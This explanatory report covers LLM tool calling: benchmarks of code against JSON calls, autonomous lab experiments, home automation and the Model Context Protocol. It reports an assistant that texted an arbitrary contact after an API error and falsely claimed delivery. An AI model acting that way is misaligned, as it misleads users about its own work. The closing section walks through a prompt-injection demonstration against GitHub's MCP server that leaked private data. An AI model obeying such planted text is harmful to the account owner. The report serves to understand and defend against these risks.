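import json\nfrom stubs import area_square\nprint(json.dumps(area_square(side=5)))
```

Python rejects this at the first backslash. The prompt included an instruction to use real line breaks. The error may have occurred because the script is itself a string in a JSON tool call, where an extra backslash turns a line break into a backslash and an n.

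Patel and colleagues interpret the failure as a gap in these models' abilities but don't investigate the cause. GPT-5.4 mini did better with code than with JSON on chained calls, which also need scripts of several lines, so the failure can't be due to a fixed inability. The way the software passed on the script may be part of the cause. Without the three models, code leads JSON by 82.3 to 78.0 percent.

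In the two curated parallel categories, code scored 14.1 points lower than JSON on average, 71.4 percent against 85.5. Broken line breaks explain some of this, because a request with several calls usually leads to a longer script. Patel and colleagues say that the gap narrows without the three models, but they don't say by how much. Code gained most on live requests with several tools to choose from, where it averaged 83.0 percent against 73.1 for JSON.

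With JSON calls, OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, scored nearly ten points below GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The scoring is a more likely explanation than worse tool calling, since strict matching can reject good answers, as in the Structured Output Benchmark. Newer models may more often write "Boston, MA" where the answer key has "Boston", and the stubs may make them less likely to add such details. If so, part of the gain from code comes from matching the answer key more closely. With code, Sol scored about the same as GPT-4o did with JSON.

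*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the verdicts of the Berkeley leaderboard and three other tests with human judgement. Patel and colleagues cite its finding that people disagreed with 20 percent of the leaderboard's verdicts when a language model did the scoring. In their own test they scored answers by fixed rules instead, but they acknowledge that the answer keys may contain errors.

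### Long chains, many calls and 128 definitions

Patel and colleagues report that on chained calls, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5 percent with JSON and 73.1 percent with code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored two points lower with code. Across all 14 models, code was better for six, equal for one and worse for seven. The Claude results contradict the paper's statement that all five Claude models did at least as well with code in every additional test.

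Patel and colleagues report that code led JSON calls by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls and had no lead on short ones. However, only ten tasks had more than 12 calls, so a few lucky answers could change this result considerably. Code also took less time for 13 of the 14 models, typically about half as long.

The chains also leave out the main difficulty of using one tool's result in another. One task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square with sides of that length. In this test the stubs contact no real tool and return only their own arguments, so the first call returns the radius, not the circumference. The model has to work out the number itself, with a line like this:

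```
circ = 2 * math.pi * 7
```

A model can do this because it learned the formula in training. Dana Ortiz's orders weren't in its training data, so it could not fill in the number for cancel_order this way. The chain test measures whether a model can plan a series of calls and do the intermediate steps on its own, but not whether it can use data from a tool.

In another test, each of the 32 tasks needed between 7 and 48 similar calls at once, such as one for each country in a list. Ten models got every task right with both methods. GPT-5 got 71.9 percent right with JSON and 96.9 percent with code, because it left out some JSON calls when a task needed more than 13.

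Claude Sonnet 5 reached a similar limit much later. With JSON, it made every call on tasks that needed up to 70, but it scored 75 percent at 72 calls and zero at 100. With code, it was still perfect at 100, since a loop over 100 countries is hardly longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 JSON calls, so the limit doesn't apply to JSON calls in general. Few requests need that many calls at once, but code used fewer tokens than JSON above about 26 calls. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and JSON used 5,097.

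Patel and colleagues also gave each model 128 tool definitions, mostly irrelevant ones, where OpenAI suggests fewer than 20. Every extra definition costs money, because the prompt grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, as *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) found. The effect on accuracy was small:

| Models | JSON: relevant tools only | JSON: 128 tools | Code: relevant tools only | Code: 128 tools |
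|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 78.1 |
| Without GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini | 82.7 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79.5 |

Patel and colleagues emphasize in the abstract that JSON lost 2.3 points while code held stable, but JSON was still more accurate on average. Code gained 5.5 points with the extra definitions, nearly all of it from the three models with the line-break problem. They suggest that the richer context helped these models find the right function, but the models may also just have written fewer broken scripts. Without those three models, the two methods are practically level at 128 tools. Each condition had only 31 requests, so a single request changes a model's score by more than three points.

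### Tools that return real results

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Abhishek Rai (2026), an independent researcher, tested code with tools that return data. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, calendars, customer records and similar work. The tasks included adding up invoices and following a chain of lookups. A program checked the company's records to see whether the model had completed each task. Rai registered the comparisons and statistical tests before the final run on 119 unseen tasks.

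| Model | JSON: tasks solved | JSON: tokens per task | Code: tasks solved | Code: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 26,602 | 99.2% | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 16,779 | 89.1% | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 74,608 | 55.5% | 7,553 |

All three models solved more tasks with code, although Gemma's small gain could be chance, and they used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens. Code saved tokens because the model searched for the tools it needed, whereas the JSON prompt contained all 42 definitions. Intermediate results also stayed in the script instead of going back through the model, as every result did with JSON.

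In a fairer comparison, a separate small model chose a few suitable tools for both methods. Code still scored higher, with 98.3 percent against 82.4 for Qwen, 93.3 against 86.6 for Gemma and 67.2 against 56.3 for Nemotron. The 119 tasks were variations on only 21 templates. When Rai allowed for this, and combined success, tokens and time in one measure, only Qwen's advantage remained statistically significant.

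These results depended heavily on whether the stubs described what each tool returns. A typical tool definition, such as the one for `cancel_order`, describes only what the tool accepts. With JSON calls, the model gets each result before it writes the next call. With a script, it has to write something like `order["order_id"]` before it has seen an order, and the script fails if the field is called `id`.

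Rai had therefore added a description of the returned data to every stub by hand. Without these descriptions, Gemma solved 66.4 percent of the tasks with code and Nemotron 16.0 percent, both about 20 points below their results with JSON. Qwen lost less than two points. A developer who wants a weaker model to write scripts should document what each tool returns.

The software that runs the agent can also affect the cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared agents that had only a command line, where each command is in effect a small program, with agents that also had separately defined tools. On the same software task, the agent program Codex used 16 times as many input tokens with the defined tools, while Claude Code used 43 percent fewer. Each figure rests on only two to four completed runs, and the study concludes that its data can't show which method is cheaper.

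### The case for JSON calls

JSON calls are easier to check before they run, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. The program that runs a call first receives its name and all its arguments. It can check them against the schema, log them, ask a person to confirm, or refuse one call and allow the next. In the script for Dana's packed orders, the order numbers aren't known until the script runs, so a person who reads it beforehand can approve the rule for choosing orders but not the specific orders.

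Constrained decoding also protects a script less than a JSON call. It can guarantee that a JSON call has a whole number for order_id, but a script takes that value from whatever list_orders returns, so constrained decoding can't check it.

Developers can get some of this control back by putting the checks in the stubs, so that each call to cancel_order goes through the same checks as a JSON call. This works only if the script has no other way to reach the order system. Ordinary Python can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet, so developers have to run the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks everything the task doesn't need.

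In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found that calling tools through code cut token use and running time, but they identified 16 kinds of attack on agents that do this. A tool's result or error message may contain text from an outsider, which the model reads before writing the next script. They recommend a sandbox and checks before and after the script runs.

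A script can also crash halfway, for example after issuing three of five refunds. If the model then corrects the error and reruns the whole script, it may issue those three refunds twice. With JSON calls, the conversation shows which refunds went through, though a model can still misread it.

A team with a handful of tools and short requests has little reason to give up JSON calls. Code makes more sense for jobs such as adding up thousands of invoices, because the model would otherwise have to read every record, and a script that only reads data can do little damage.

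### APIs that don't behave

The tools in these comparisons do more or less what their definitions promise. Real APIs have odd rules, show advertisements and break down. In January 2026, researchers from Amazon, the Korean university KAIST and two American universities published a test of how agents cope, *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026). It has 86 working functions for a household assistant and 300 conversations, with eight kinds of problem built in:

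| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Special formatting rules | A tracking number has to be "UPS-16", not "16" |
| Functions with similar names | `search_product` and `search_inventory` |
| Required order of calls | A lamp must be on before its color can change |
| Missing details | A temperature setting with no unit |
| Notices in the results | A list of other functions the user might like |
| Irrelevant content in the results | Sponsored entries among search results |
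| Limited features | A search that works only for recent messages |
| System failures | A cryptic database error |

The researchers tested ten models, none newer than 2025. For four of the problems, they kept the earlier conversation correct and measured how often the models made the right call with and without the problem. Notices lowered accuracy only slightly, from 75.3 to 73.4 percent. Similar names lowered it from 48.0 to 43.4 percent, and special formatting rules from 66.3 to 58.5 percent. Irrelevant content lowered it the most, from 59.8 to 47.0 percent.

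The paper reports this last result as a drop of 27.3 percent, which comes from dividing the 12.8-point loss by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives about 21 percent. The same correction reduces the paper's average drop across the four problems from 12.0 percent to about 11 percent. When problems accumulated over a conversation, the reported drop averaged 34.3 percent and reached 63.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the researchers calculated these figures the same way, the usual method would give about 26 and 39 percent.

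In one conversation, a user asked for ten quick recipes and then for details of the fifth and seventh. The search results had included sponsored recipes, which the assistant correctly left out of its list. But when asked for the details, it fetched two of the sponsored recipes. A script that checked the field marking recipes as sponsored could have removed them reliably, if the model had information about that field. The models in this test wrote JSON calls, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done with code.

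Some models dealt with errors by changing the task. One user asked an assistant to text the last person who had messaged them. The assistant requested the last ten messages, and the API responded that it could retrieve only recent ones. The assistant could sensibly have requested three messages next. Instead, it looked up the user's contacts, texted John Hill because he came first in the list, and told the user that it had delivered the message. The call had a real contact and a text, so it would have passed a schema check.

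## Driving laboratory equipment: Coscientist and later systems

In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to the API of a laboratory robot, so that the model could write instructions for the robot to move liquids. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, called Coscientist. Coscientist's models are long out of date, but later laboratory systems still face the problems it ran into.

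### Four commands and a manual

At the centre of Coscientist was the Planner, a GPT-4 chat whose instructions defined four commands:

| Command | What the surrounding software did |
|---|---|
| GOOGLE | Had a second language model search the web and report back |
| DOCUMENTATION | Found and summarised the relevant parts of a machine's manual |
| PYTHON | Ran the Planner's code in an isolated environment |
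| EXPERIMENT | Ran the Planner's code on laboratory hardware, or gave people a procedure to follow |

The software returned each result to the Planner as a new message, in the same kind of loop that agents use today. If the code failed, the Planner could rewrite it.

The main robot was the Opentrons OT-2, which moves measured amounts of liquid between the wells of plastic plates and has a Python API. Boiko and colleagues put the first page of its documentation in the Planner's prompt. They converted the other sections into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. When the Planner sent a query, the software converted it into an embedding and returned the sections with the most similar embeddings. Gorilla's retriever worked similarly, but Gorilla had also been trained on API documentation, while GPT-4 relied on the documentation supplied while it worked.

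GPT-4 had no other source of information about the Opentrons heater–shaker, a module that warms and mixes a plate, because Opentrons released it after the model's training data ended.

Emerald Cloud Lab was a harder test because its customers send experiments over the internet in the company's own programming language, which GPT-4 did not know. Given a guide to the available functions, Coscientist picked the right one for analysing a caffeine sample. Another copy of GPT-4 condensed that function's documentation, and the Planner wrote a call that the laboratory ran successfully. The laboratory's software chose most of the settings. The call was correct, but the results show that the machine injected an air bubble along with the sample, which made the measurement flawed.

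### Two reactions and a wrong method name

The first jobs for the OT-2 were simple, such as colouring every other row of a plate. In a harder one, Coscientist had to work out which colour of liquid, red, yellow or blue, was in each of three wells. It requested light measurements and wrote code to analyse them, but solved the problem only after a prompt to think about how colours absorb light.

Boiko and colleagues then asked Coscientist to carry out two well-known reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, which chemists use to join carbon-based molecules. One plate held the possible ingredients, including some that suit only one reaction. Coscientist looked up the reactions on the web, and about half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. It chose suitable ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot.

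The program used the wrong name for a heater–shaker method. Coscientist searched the documentation and corrected the name, and the new version ran. Chemical analysis of the mixtures then found the intended product of each reaction, which shows that both reactions worked, but not how efficiently.

People chose the task and the available ingredients beforehand and moved the plates by hand, but Boiko and colleagues say that no human made decisions during the experiment.

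The API gave GPT-4 access to the robot and a way to discover some of its own mistakes, such as wrong method names. In an ordinary chat, a wrong method name stays in the code until the user tries to run it. But a program with the right method names and an unsuitable ingredient would have run just as smoothly, and only the chemical analysis would have revealed the problem.

### Learning from results

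To see whether GPT-4 could use earlier results, Boiko and colleagues turned two published datasets of reactions into a game. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model proposed a set of conditions in JSON and received the yield from the dataset, so no robot was involved. They scored each proposal like this:

```
normalized advantage = (yield − average yield) / (maximum yield − average yield)
```

If the average yield is 40 percent and the maximum 90, a proposal that yields 65 percent scores 0.5. Random choices score zero on average.

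GPT-4's scores rose over the rounds, and on the Suzuki data it beat a standard optimisation method. GPT-3.5 produced very few usable results, mainly because it failed to follow the required JSON format. One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-4's training data may have included the datasets. Boiko and colleagues argue that GPT-4's first guesses would then have been better, which is reasonable but not conclusive.

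They also worried about dual use, meaning that a system built for legitimate chemistry could help someone cause harm. They released only a simpler version, withholding the full code, data and prompts until the United States regulates AI and its scientific uses. But they said other developers could reproduce the results with existing agent software, so withholding the code offers limited protection.

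*GPT-Lab* (2023), another robotic chemistry project, reports that GPT often gave inaccurate answers. Its developers had to add automatic checks and retries, which made the system considerably more expensive to run. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from February 2026, still describes most work with language models on catalysts as proof of concept, with narrow tasks and a lot of human oversight.

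### GPT-5 and thousands of protein mixtures

In the same month, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a much larger experiment. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for a cheaper way to do cell-free protein synthesis. This method mixes DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) and chemicals to make proteins without growing living cells. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture makes.

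GPT-5 designed mixtures for plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four wells per mixture, and the remaining wells held controls and reference samples. Ginkgo's robots in Boston filled the plates, incubated them and measured the glow. Software sent the protein amounts back to GPT-5 as JSON, and GPT-5 used them to design the next round.

Over six rounds in six months, the robots ran 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Smith and colleagues also give overall totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which are the figures in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). The larger totals presumably include plates outside the six rounds.

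If GPT-5 had suggested the same mixtures in a chat, someone would have had to copy tens of thousands of recipes into the robots' software and the measurements back into the chat. With the API, GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse a set of results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

### What the schema caught

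Coscientist wrote code for the robot itself. Smith and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-5 less freedom. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that control the machines, and GPT-5 supplied only a JSON description of each plate. In simplified form, with invented names and amounts, one mixture could look like this:

```
{
  "replicates": 4,
  "reagents": [
    {"name": "buffer", "volume_nl": 1500},
    {"name": "ribose", "volume_nl": 800},
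    {"name": "water", "volume_nl": 8700}
  ]
}
```

Before any robot moved, software checked the plate with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The schema had three levels. The top level checked the layout of the plate and its controls, the middle level checked that each mixture had the right number of copies, and the lowest level checked that every ingredient was available and had a permitted volume.

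A schema can check more here than it can for the shop's cancel_order tool, because whether a robot can make a mixture depends largely on the listed ingredients and volumes. But it can't check whether the mixture will produce any protein, which was the purpose of the experiment.

Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as they needed because some failed the check. They report that two of the 480 plates that ran had a fundamental design flaw. This figure is impressive for the whole system, but it is a poor measure of how often GPT-5 made mistakes because it leaves out the rejected designs.

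On one of the two plates, GPT-5 had changed the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received more liquid than the plan allowed. Joy Jiao of OpenAI described what seems to be the same incident to Scientific American. In Jiao's account, GPT-5 added so many new ingredients that it set the amount of water below zero, and the laboratory ran the experiment anyway with a slightly larger total volume. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this.

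The other plate came from a mistake in GPT-5's own code, which divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well ended up with only two of the variable ingredients, glucose and ribose, and no well produced any protein.

### Where the 40 percent came from

The laboratory of the bioengineer Michael Jewett held the previous record for low cost, with a mixture that made the protein for 698 dollars per gram and yielded 2.39 grams per litre. The best mixture from the GPT-5 experiment made it for 422 dollars per gram, 40 percent less, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre.

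About half of this improvement comes from the higher yield and half from a cheaper mixture. Multiplying each mixture's cost per gram by its yield gives roughly 1,280 dollars per litre for the new mixture and 1,680 for Jewett's. Most of that saving comes from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. People seem to have chosen the amounts of both, since the standard procedure fixed them. GPT-5's main contribution was probably to find other ingredients that got more protein out of less lysate and DNA.

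People also helped to raise the yield. In the first round, wells with the same mixture gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions to make the robots' measurements more reliable. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, which the preprint calls Step 3. By then the staff had improved the lysate and the DNA, and GPT-5 had received internet access, data analysis tools and Jewett's paper. Because these changes overlapped, the contribution of each one is unclear, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* also points out.

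The best evidence for GPT-5's own contribution is that, before it had the paper, it suggested replacing some costly ingredients, called NTPs, with cheaper relatives called NMPs, a change central to Jewett's result. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett nevertheless called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his own. He was more enthusiastic in Scientific American, calling the result "a pretty big deal".

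The comparison is also with a published recipe, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 chose mixtures better than an ordinary optimisation program would have with the same robots. All of the preprint's authors work or used to work for the two companies, which paid for the study. The preprint had not been peer reviewed by June, according to Michigan Public (2026).

The 422-dollar record comes from small tubes that people prepared by hand, because a fair comparison with Jewett's tubes required it. In the robots' 384-well plates, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid. Another mixture made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, compared with about 0.25 for Jewett's mixture, and cost only 430 dollars per gram in tubes.

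It's also unclear how well the results carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their mixtures on twelve others, and a standard laboratory test detected only six, although a different test detected nine.

Researchers quoted in a Nature newsletter, reposted by Briefly's *Daily briefing*, say that such laboratories struggle with tasks that need dexterity and may not suit experiments without a clear measure of progress. A glowing protein provides an unusually clear measure, so a model can learn from thousands of results without a person interpreting each one.

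OpenAI acknowledges that a model able to improve laboratory procedures may affect biosecurity. It says it assesses and limits such risks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The Decoder notes that the preprint describes no concrete measures beyond that.

### A house with five kinds of call

Most API calls with physical effects are far more modest, such as turning off a lamp. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies such calls in Wactorz, an open-source home automation system. Three of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the company that hosts Wactorz's code.

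Wactorz uses a language model at five points, and Kasnesis and colleagues tested nine models at each, using device lists from a real household and office. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models. The two Gemma models ran on a local computer and the two Claude models on Anthropic's servers.

| Task | Output | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
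|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | One of four labels | 83.3 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Identify the management task | One of ten labels | 89.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Control devices | JSON list of commands | 56.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | JSON plan | 46.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Write a program for it | Python | 34.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

For "turn off the hall lamp", the model should write something like this:

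```
[{"domain": "light", "service": "turn_off", "entity_id": "light.hall_lamp"}]
```

In 39 of the 116 device tests, the user asked for something the building didn't have, such as a particular lamp, and the right answer was an empty list. Gemma 4 E2B issued a command in 87.2 percent of these cases. Qwen3.5 0.8B never did, but only because it answered all 116 requests with an empty list, so it scored 33.6 percent without controlling any device.

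Constrained decoding would not have solved the problem. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 unwanted commands named a real device, so a mask that allowed only real devices would have let them through. Error messages would not have helped either, because a command to turn off the wrong lamp runs without error, unlike Coscientist's wrong method name, which stopped its program from working.

The device task was also the most expensive, because the prompt listed every device in the building. It accounted for 81 percent of the cost of running all the tests on Sonnet 5. A local model, Gemma 4 12B, got 95.7 percent of these requests right, so developers can save most of the money by using a large model only for plans and programs. In a live test of 46 requests, this arrangement succeeded 39 times for 0.70 dollars. Using Sonnet 5 for everything succeeded 40 times for 2.47 dollars, and using only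 local models succeeded 36 times with no API charges. One person judged all the results and knew which arrangement had produced them.

The large model also made the most dramatic mistake. A user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the living-room door opened. The system switched on every light in the house when Sonnet 5 handled every step, but replied that there was no door sensor when local models handled the first steps.

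Writing programs was the only task on which both Claude models did significantly better than Gemma 4 26B. As with Coscientist, the models had to use an unfamiliar API from its description. Here the description was short and included in the prompt, with examples of right and wrong code. Gemma lost most of its points on functions whose correct use goes against common Python habits. For example, programmers usually write `await` before an operation that takes time, but the prompt rules it out for four of the system's functions.

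Even Sonnet 5's perfect score shows only that its code compiled and defined the right functions. In the live test, some correctly written programs failed because a Wactorz function always returned an empty list of measurements. The programs kept running but read zero every time.

Several of the live requests never reached this step because Wactorz recognised them as common cases and started a ready-made program. This cost nothing and avoided the risk of the model writing faulty code. Ginkgo's staff had made much the same choice by writing the robots' programs themselves.

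## The Model Context Protocol and the GitHub attack demonstration of 2025

Before a model can control a robot or a lamp, someone has to write the software that connects them. Without a shared standard, developers have to repeat this work for every pair of application and service.

If five AI applications each need their own connector for each of the same 20 services, developers have to write 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, they write one client program for each application and one server program for each service, or 25 programs in total.

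Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) gives as the reason that every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the AI application is the host. It runs a separate client for each server it connects to. A server is a small program that offers a service's tools. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates two clients when a user connects it to servers for the error-tracking service Sentry and for local files.

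The file server runs on the user's computer, while Sentry's server runs on Sentry's machines and handles many clients over the internet. Both exchange the same kinds of messages.

Servers can also offer resources, such as the contents of a file, and ready-made prompts. Tools matter most here because they let a model change things.

### One exchange in JSON-RPC

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a simple convention for requests written in JSON. A request names a method and has an id. The response repeats the id and contains either a result or an error. A message without an id is a notification, which needs no response.

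Suppose the shop puts its order system behind an MCP server. Until July 2026, an exchange began with a handshake, in which the client sent a message like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
    "clientInfo": {"name": "shop-chat", "version": "1.0"}
  }
}
```

The server replied with its own version, name and capabilities, and the client confirmed with a notification. According to the earlier Model Context Protocol (2025) overview, this exchange let the two programs agree on a version and avoid requests the other side couldn't handle. The `elicitation` entry, for instance, means the client can ask the user a question.

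Next, the client sends a request with the method `tools/list`, and the server responds with its tool definitions:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "cancel_order",
        "description": "Cancel an order that has not yet shipped.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "integer"}},
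          "required": ["order_id"]
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

This is nearly the same definition that the shop's developers wrote for OpenAI's models, but now any MCP host can fetch it. The host combines the definitions from all its servers into one list for the model.

When the customer asks to cancel order 4471, the model writes a tool call in whatever format it learned in post-training. The host reads the call, finds the server that offers the tool, and has the client send this:

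```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": 4471}
  }
}
```

So the model doesn't need to know JSON-RPC. It chooses the tool and the arguments, and ordinary software writes the rest of the message. The server cancels the order and returns the result:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Order 4471 is cancelled."}],
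    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the client asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error, which a model can seldom do much about. If the order has already shipped, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a written explanation. The host should pass this result to the model, which may then correct its call, much as Coscientist corrected a wrong method name.

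A server can also publish a schema that describes what a tool returns. Abhishek Rai had to add this kind of description by hand for models that write scripts.

### What the July 2026 version changed

The current version of the specification, dated July 28, 2026, removes the handshake. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, this was one of the changes developers had requested most. A busy service runs many copies of its server, so under the old scheme a later request could reach a copy that had no record of the handshake, unless the copies shared their records.

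Now each request carries everything the server needs to know about the client. The call to cancel the order looks like this when it travels over the web:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: cancel_order
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "cancel_order",
    "arguments": {"order_id": 4471},
    "_meta": {
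      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "shop-chat", "version": "1.0"}
    }
  }
}
```

A client can retrieve a server's capabilities beforehand by sending a `server/discover` request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires every server to support this request, but clients don't have to send it.

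The new version also removes sessions, in which a server kept track of one client's earlier requests. If a server has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, it returns an identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes in later calls. The project's developers say this works better because the model can read the identifier and use it with several tools.

It also gives the model another value to copy. A mistake in a long random identifier will almost always produce an error, because the miscopied identifier is unlikely to match any basket. Miscopying an order number is riskier, because the wrong number may belong to another order.

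Another change gives servers a better way to catch such mistakes. Instead of cancelling the order at once, the shop's server can return a question:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Cancel order 4471 (one lamp, packed)?",
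          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean"}},
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The client shows the question to the customer, then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Earlier versions allowed such questions too, but only over a connection that stayed open. The order's contents come from the shop's database, not the model, so if the model had written 4417, the customer would see the wrong item and could refuse.

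The other changes are mostly technical. Clients can store tool lists for a stated time. Servers should list their tools in a fixed order, which keeps the start of the prompt the same so that the host can reuse earlier computation. The project has also tightened the login rules. It has marked several older features for removal but will keep them for at least twelve months.

### Adoption and governance

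Developers took up MCP quickly. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the official development kits, 10,000 active servers, and support in ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and other products. By July 2026, monthly downloads were over 400 million according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and close to half a billion according to the project's announcement of the same day.

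Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated systems often download the same package again each time they build a program. A better measure comes from Honeycomb, a monitoring software company, whose director of AI strategy reports in the project's announcement that agents now make nearly 20 percent of the interactive queries on its service.

Anthropic donated the protocol in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) describes the new owner as a fund under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many other open-source projects. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among others. Competitors can therefore build on MCP without depending on Anthropic's goodwill.

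Core Maintainers decide which proposals enter the specification. Two Lead Maintainers rank above them: David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol, and Den Delimarsky. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers plan to publish a version every six months, and the next is due on March 30, 2027.

### The GitHub demonstration

MCP makes it easy to give an agent access to private data and to text written by strangers. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed what can go wrong when one agent has access to both.

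The attack demonstration used GitHub's official MCP server, which gives an agent access to a user's repositories, the folders that hold each project's files. A repository can be public or private. On a public one, anyone with a GitHub account can post an issue, which is usually a bug report or a request for a change.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. They posted an issue on the public repository with text written to look like instructions to an agent, a technique called prompt injection. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, in Claude Desktop, to look at the public repository's open issues.

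| Step | What happened | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider posted an issue on the public repository | Anyone may post issues there |
| 2 | The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues | The owner had connected the agent to the account |
| 3 | The agent fetched the issues, including the planted one | The issues were public |
| 4 | The agent read files in the owner's private repositories | It used the owner's access rights |
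| 5 | The agent put private details into a pull request on the public repository | The owner may open pull requests there |

The pull request, which anyone on the internet could read, listed the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner demonstrated the attack on repositories they had set up themselves, using an issue they had planted, and they don't describe an outsider using the method on a real victim. They call the problem a critical vulnerability in the GitHub integration but also say that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem on its own. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise describes the attack as a proof of concept that exploits no bug in the server.

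Invariant Labs reports one successful run with one model and doesn't say how many attempts it took. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The company claims that the attack affects every agent using GitHub's server, whatever the model. All such agents are exposed, since they read outsiders' text with the owner's access, but models may differ in whether they follow instructions in that text, and the company tested only Claude. It also sells tools for detecting such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

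### Why valid calls gave no protection

Every call in the demonstration used an existing tool, had arguments that fit the tool's schema, and passed GitHub's permission checks because it was made with the owner's credentials. Constrained decoding would not have stopped the attack, because it only prevents calls that break the format.

The attack reached the model through its prompt, which after step 3 contained the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the owner's request and the text of the issues in one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where a tool result begins, and software can prevent outsiders from forging them. But the words of an issue still affect the model's next prediction, as they must for the model to summarise the issue.

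The note in the XML version of Dana Ortiz's record, "Leave parcels with Sam next door", is a harmless example of an instruction, meant for a courier, that the shop stores as data. An XML parser can't confuse the note with a command, because it interprets only the tags and passes on the words between them. But a language model responds to what the words mean, and an instruction means the same thing whether it comes from the user or from a note.

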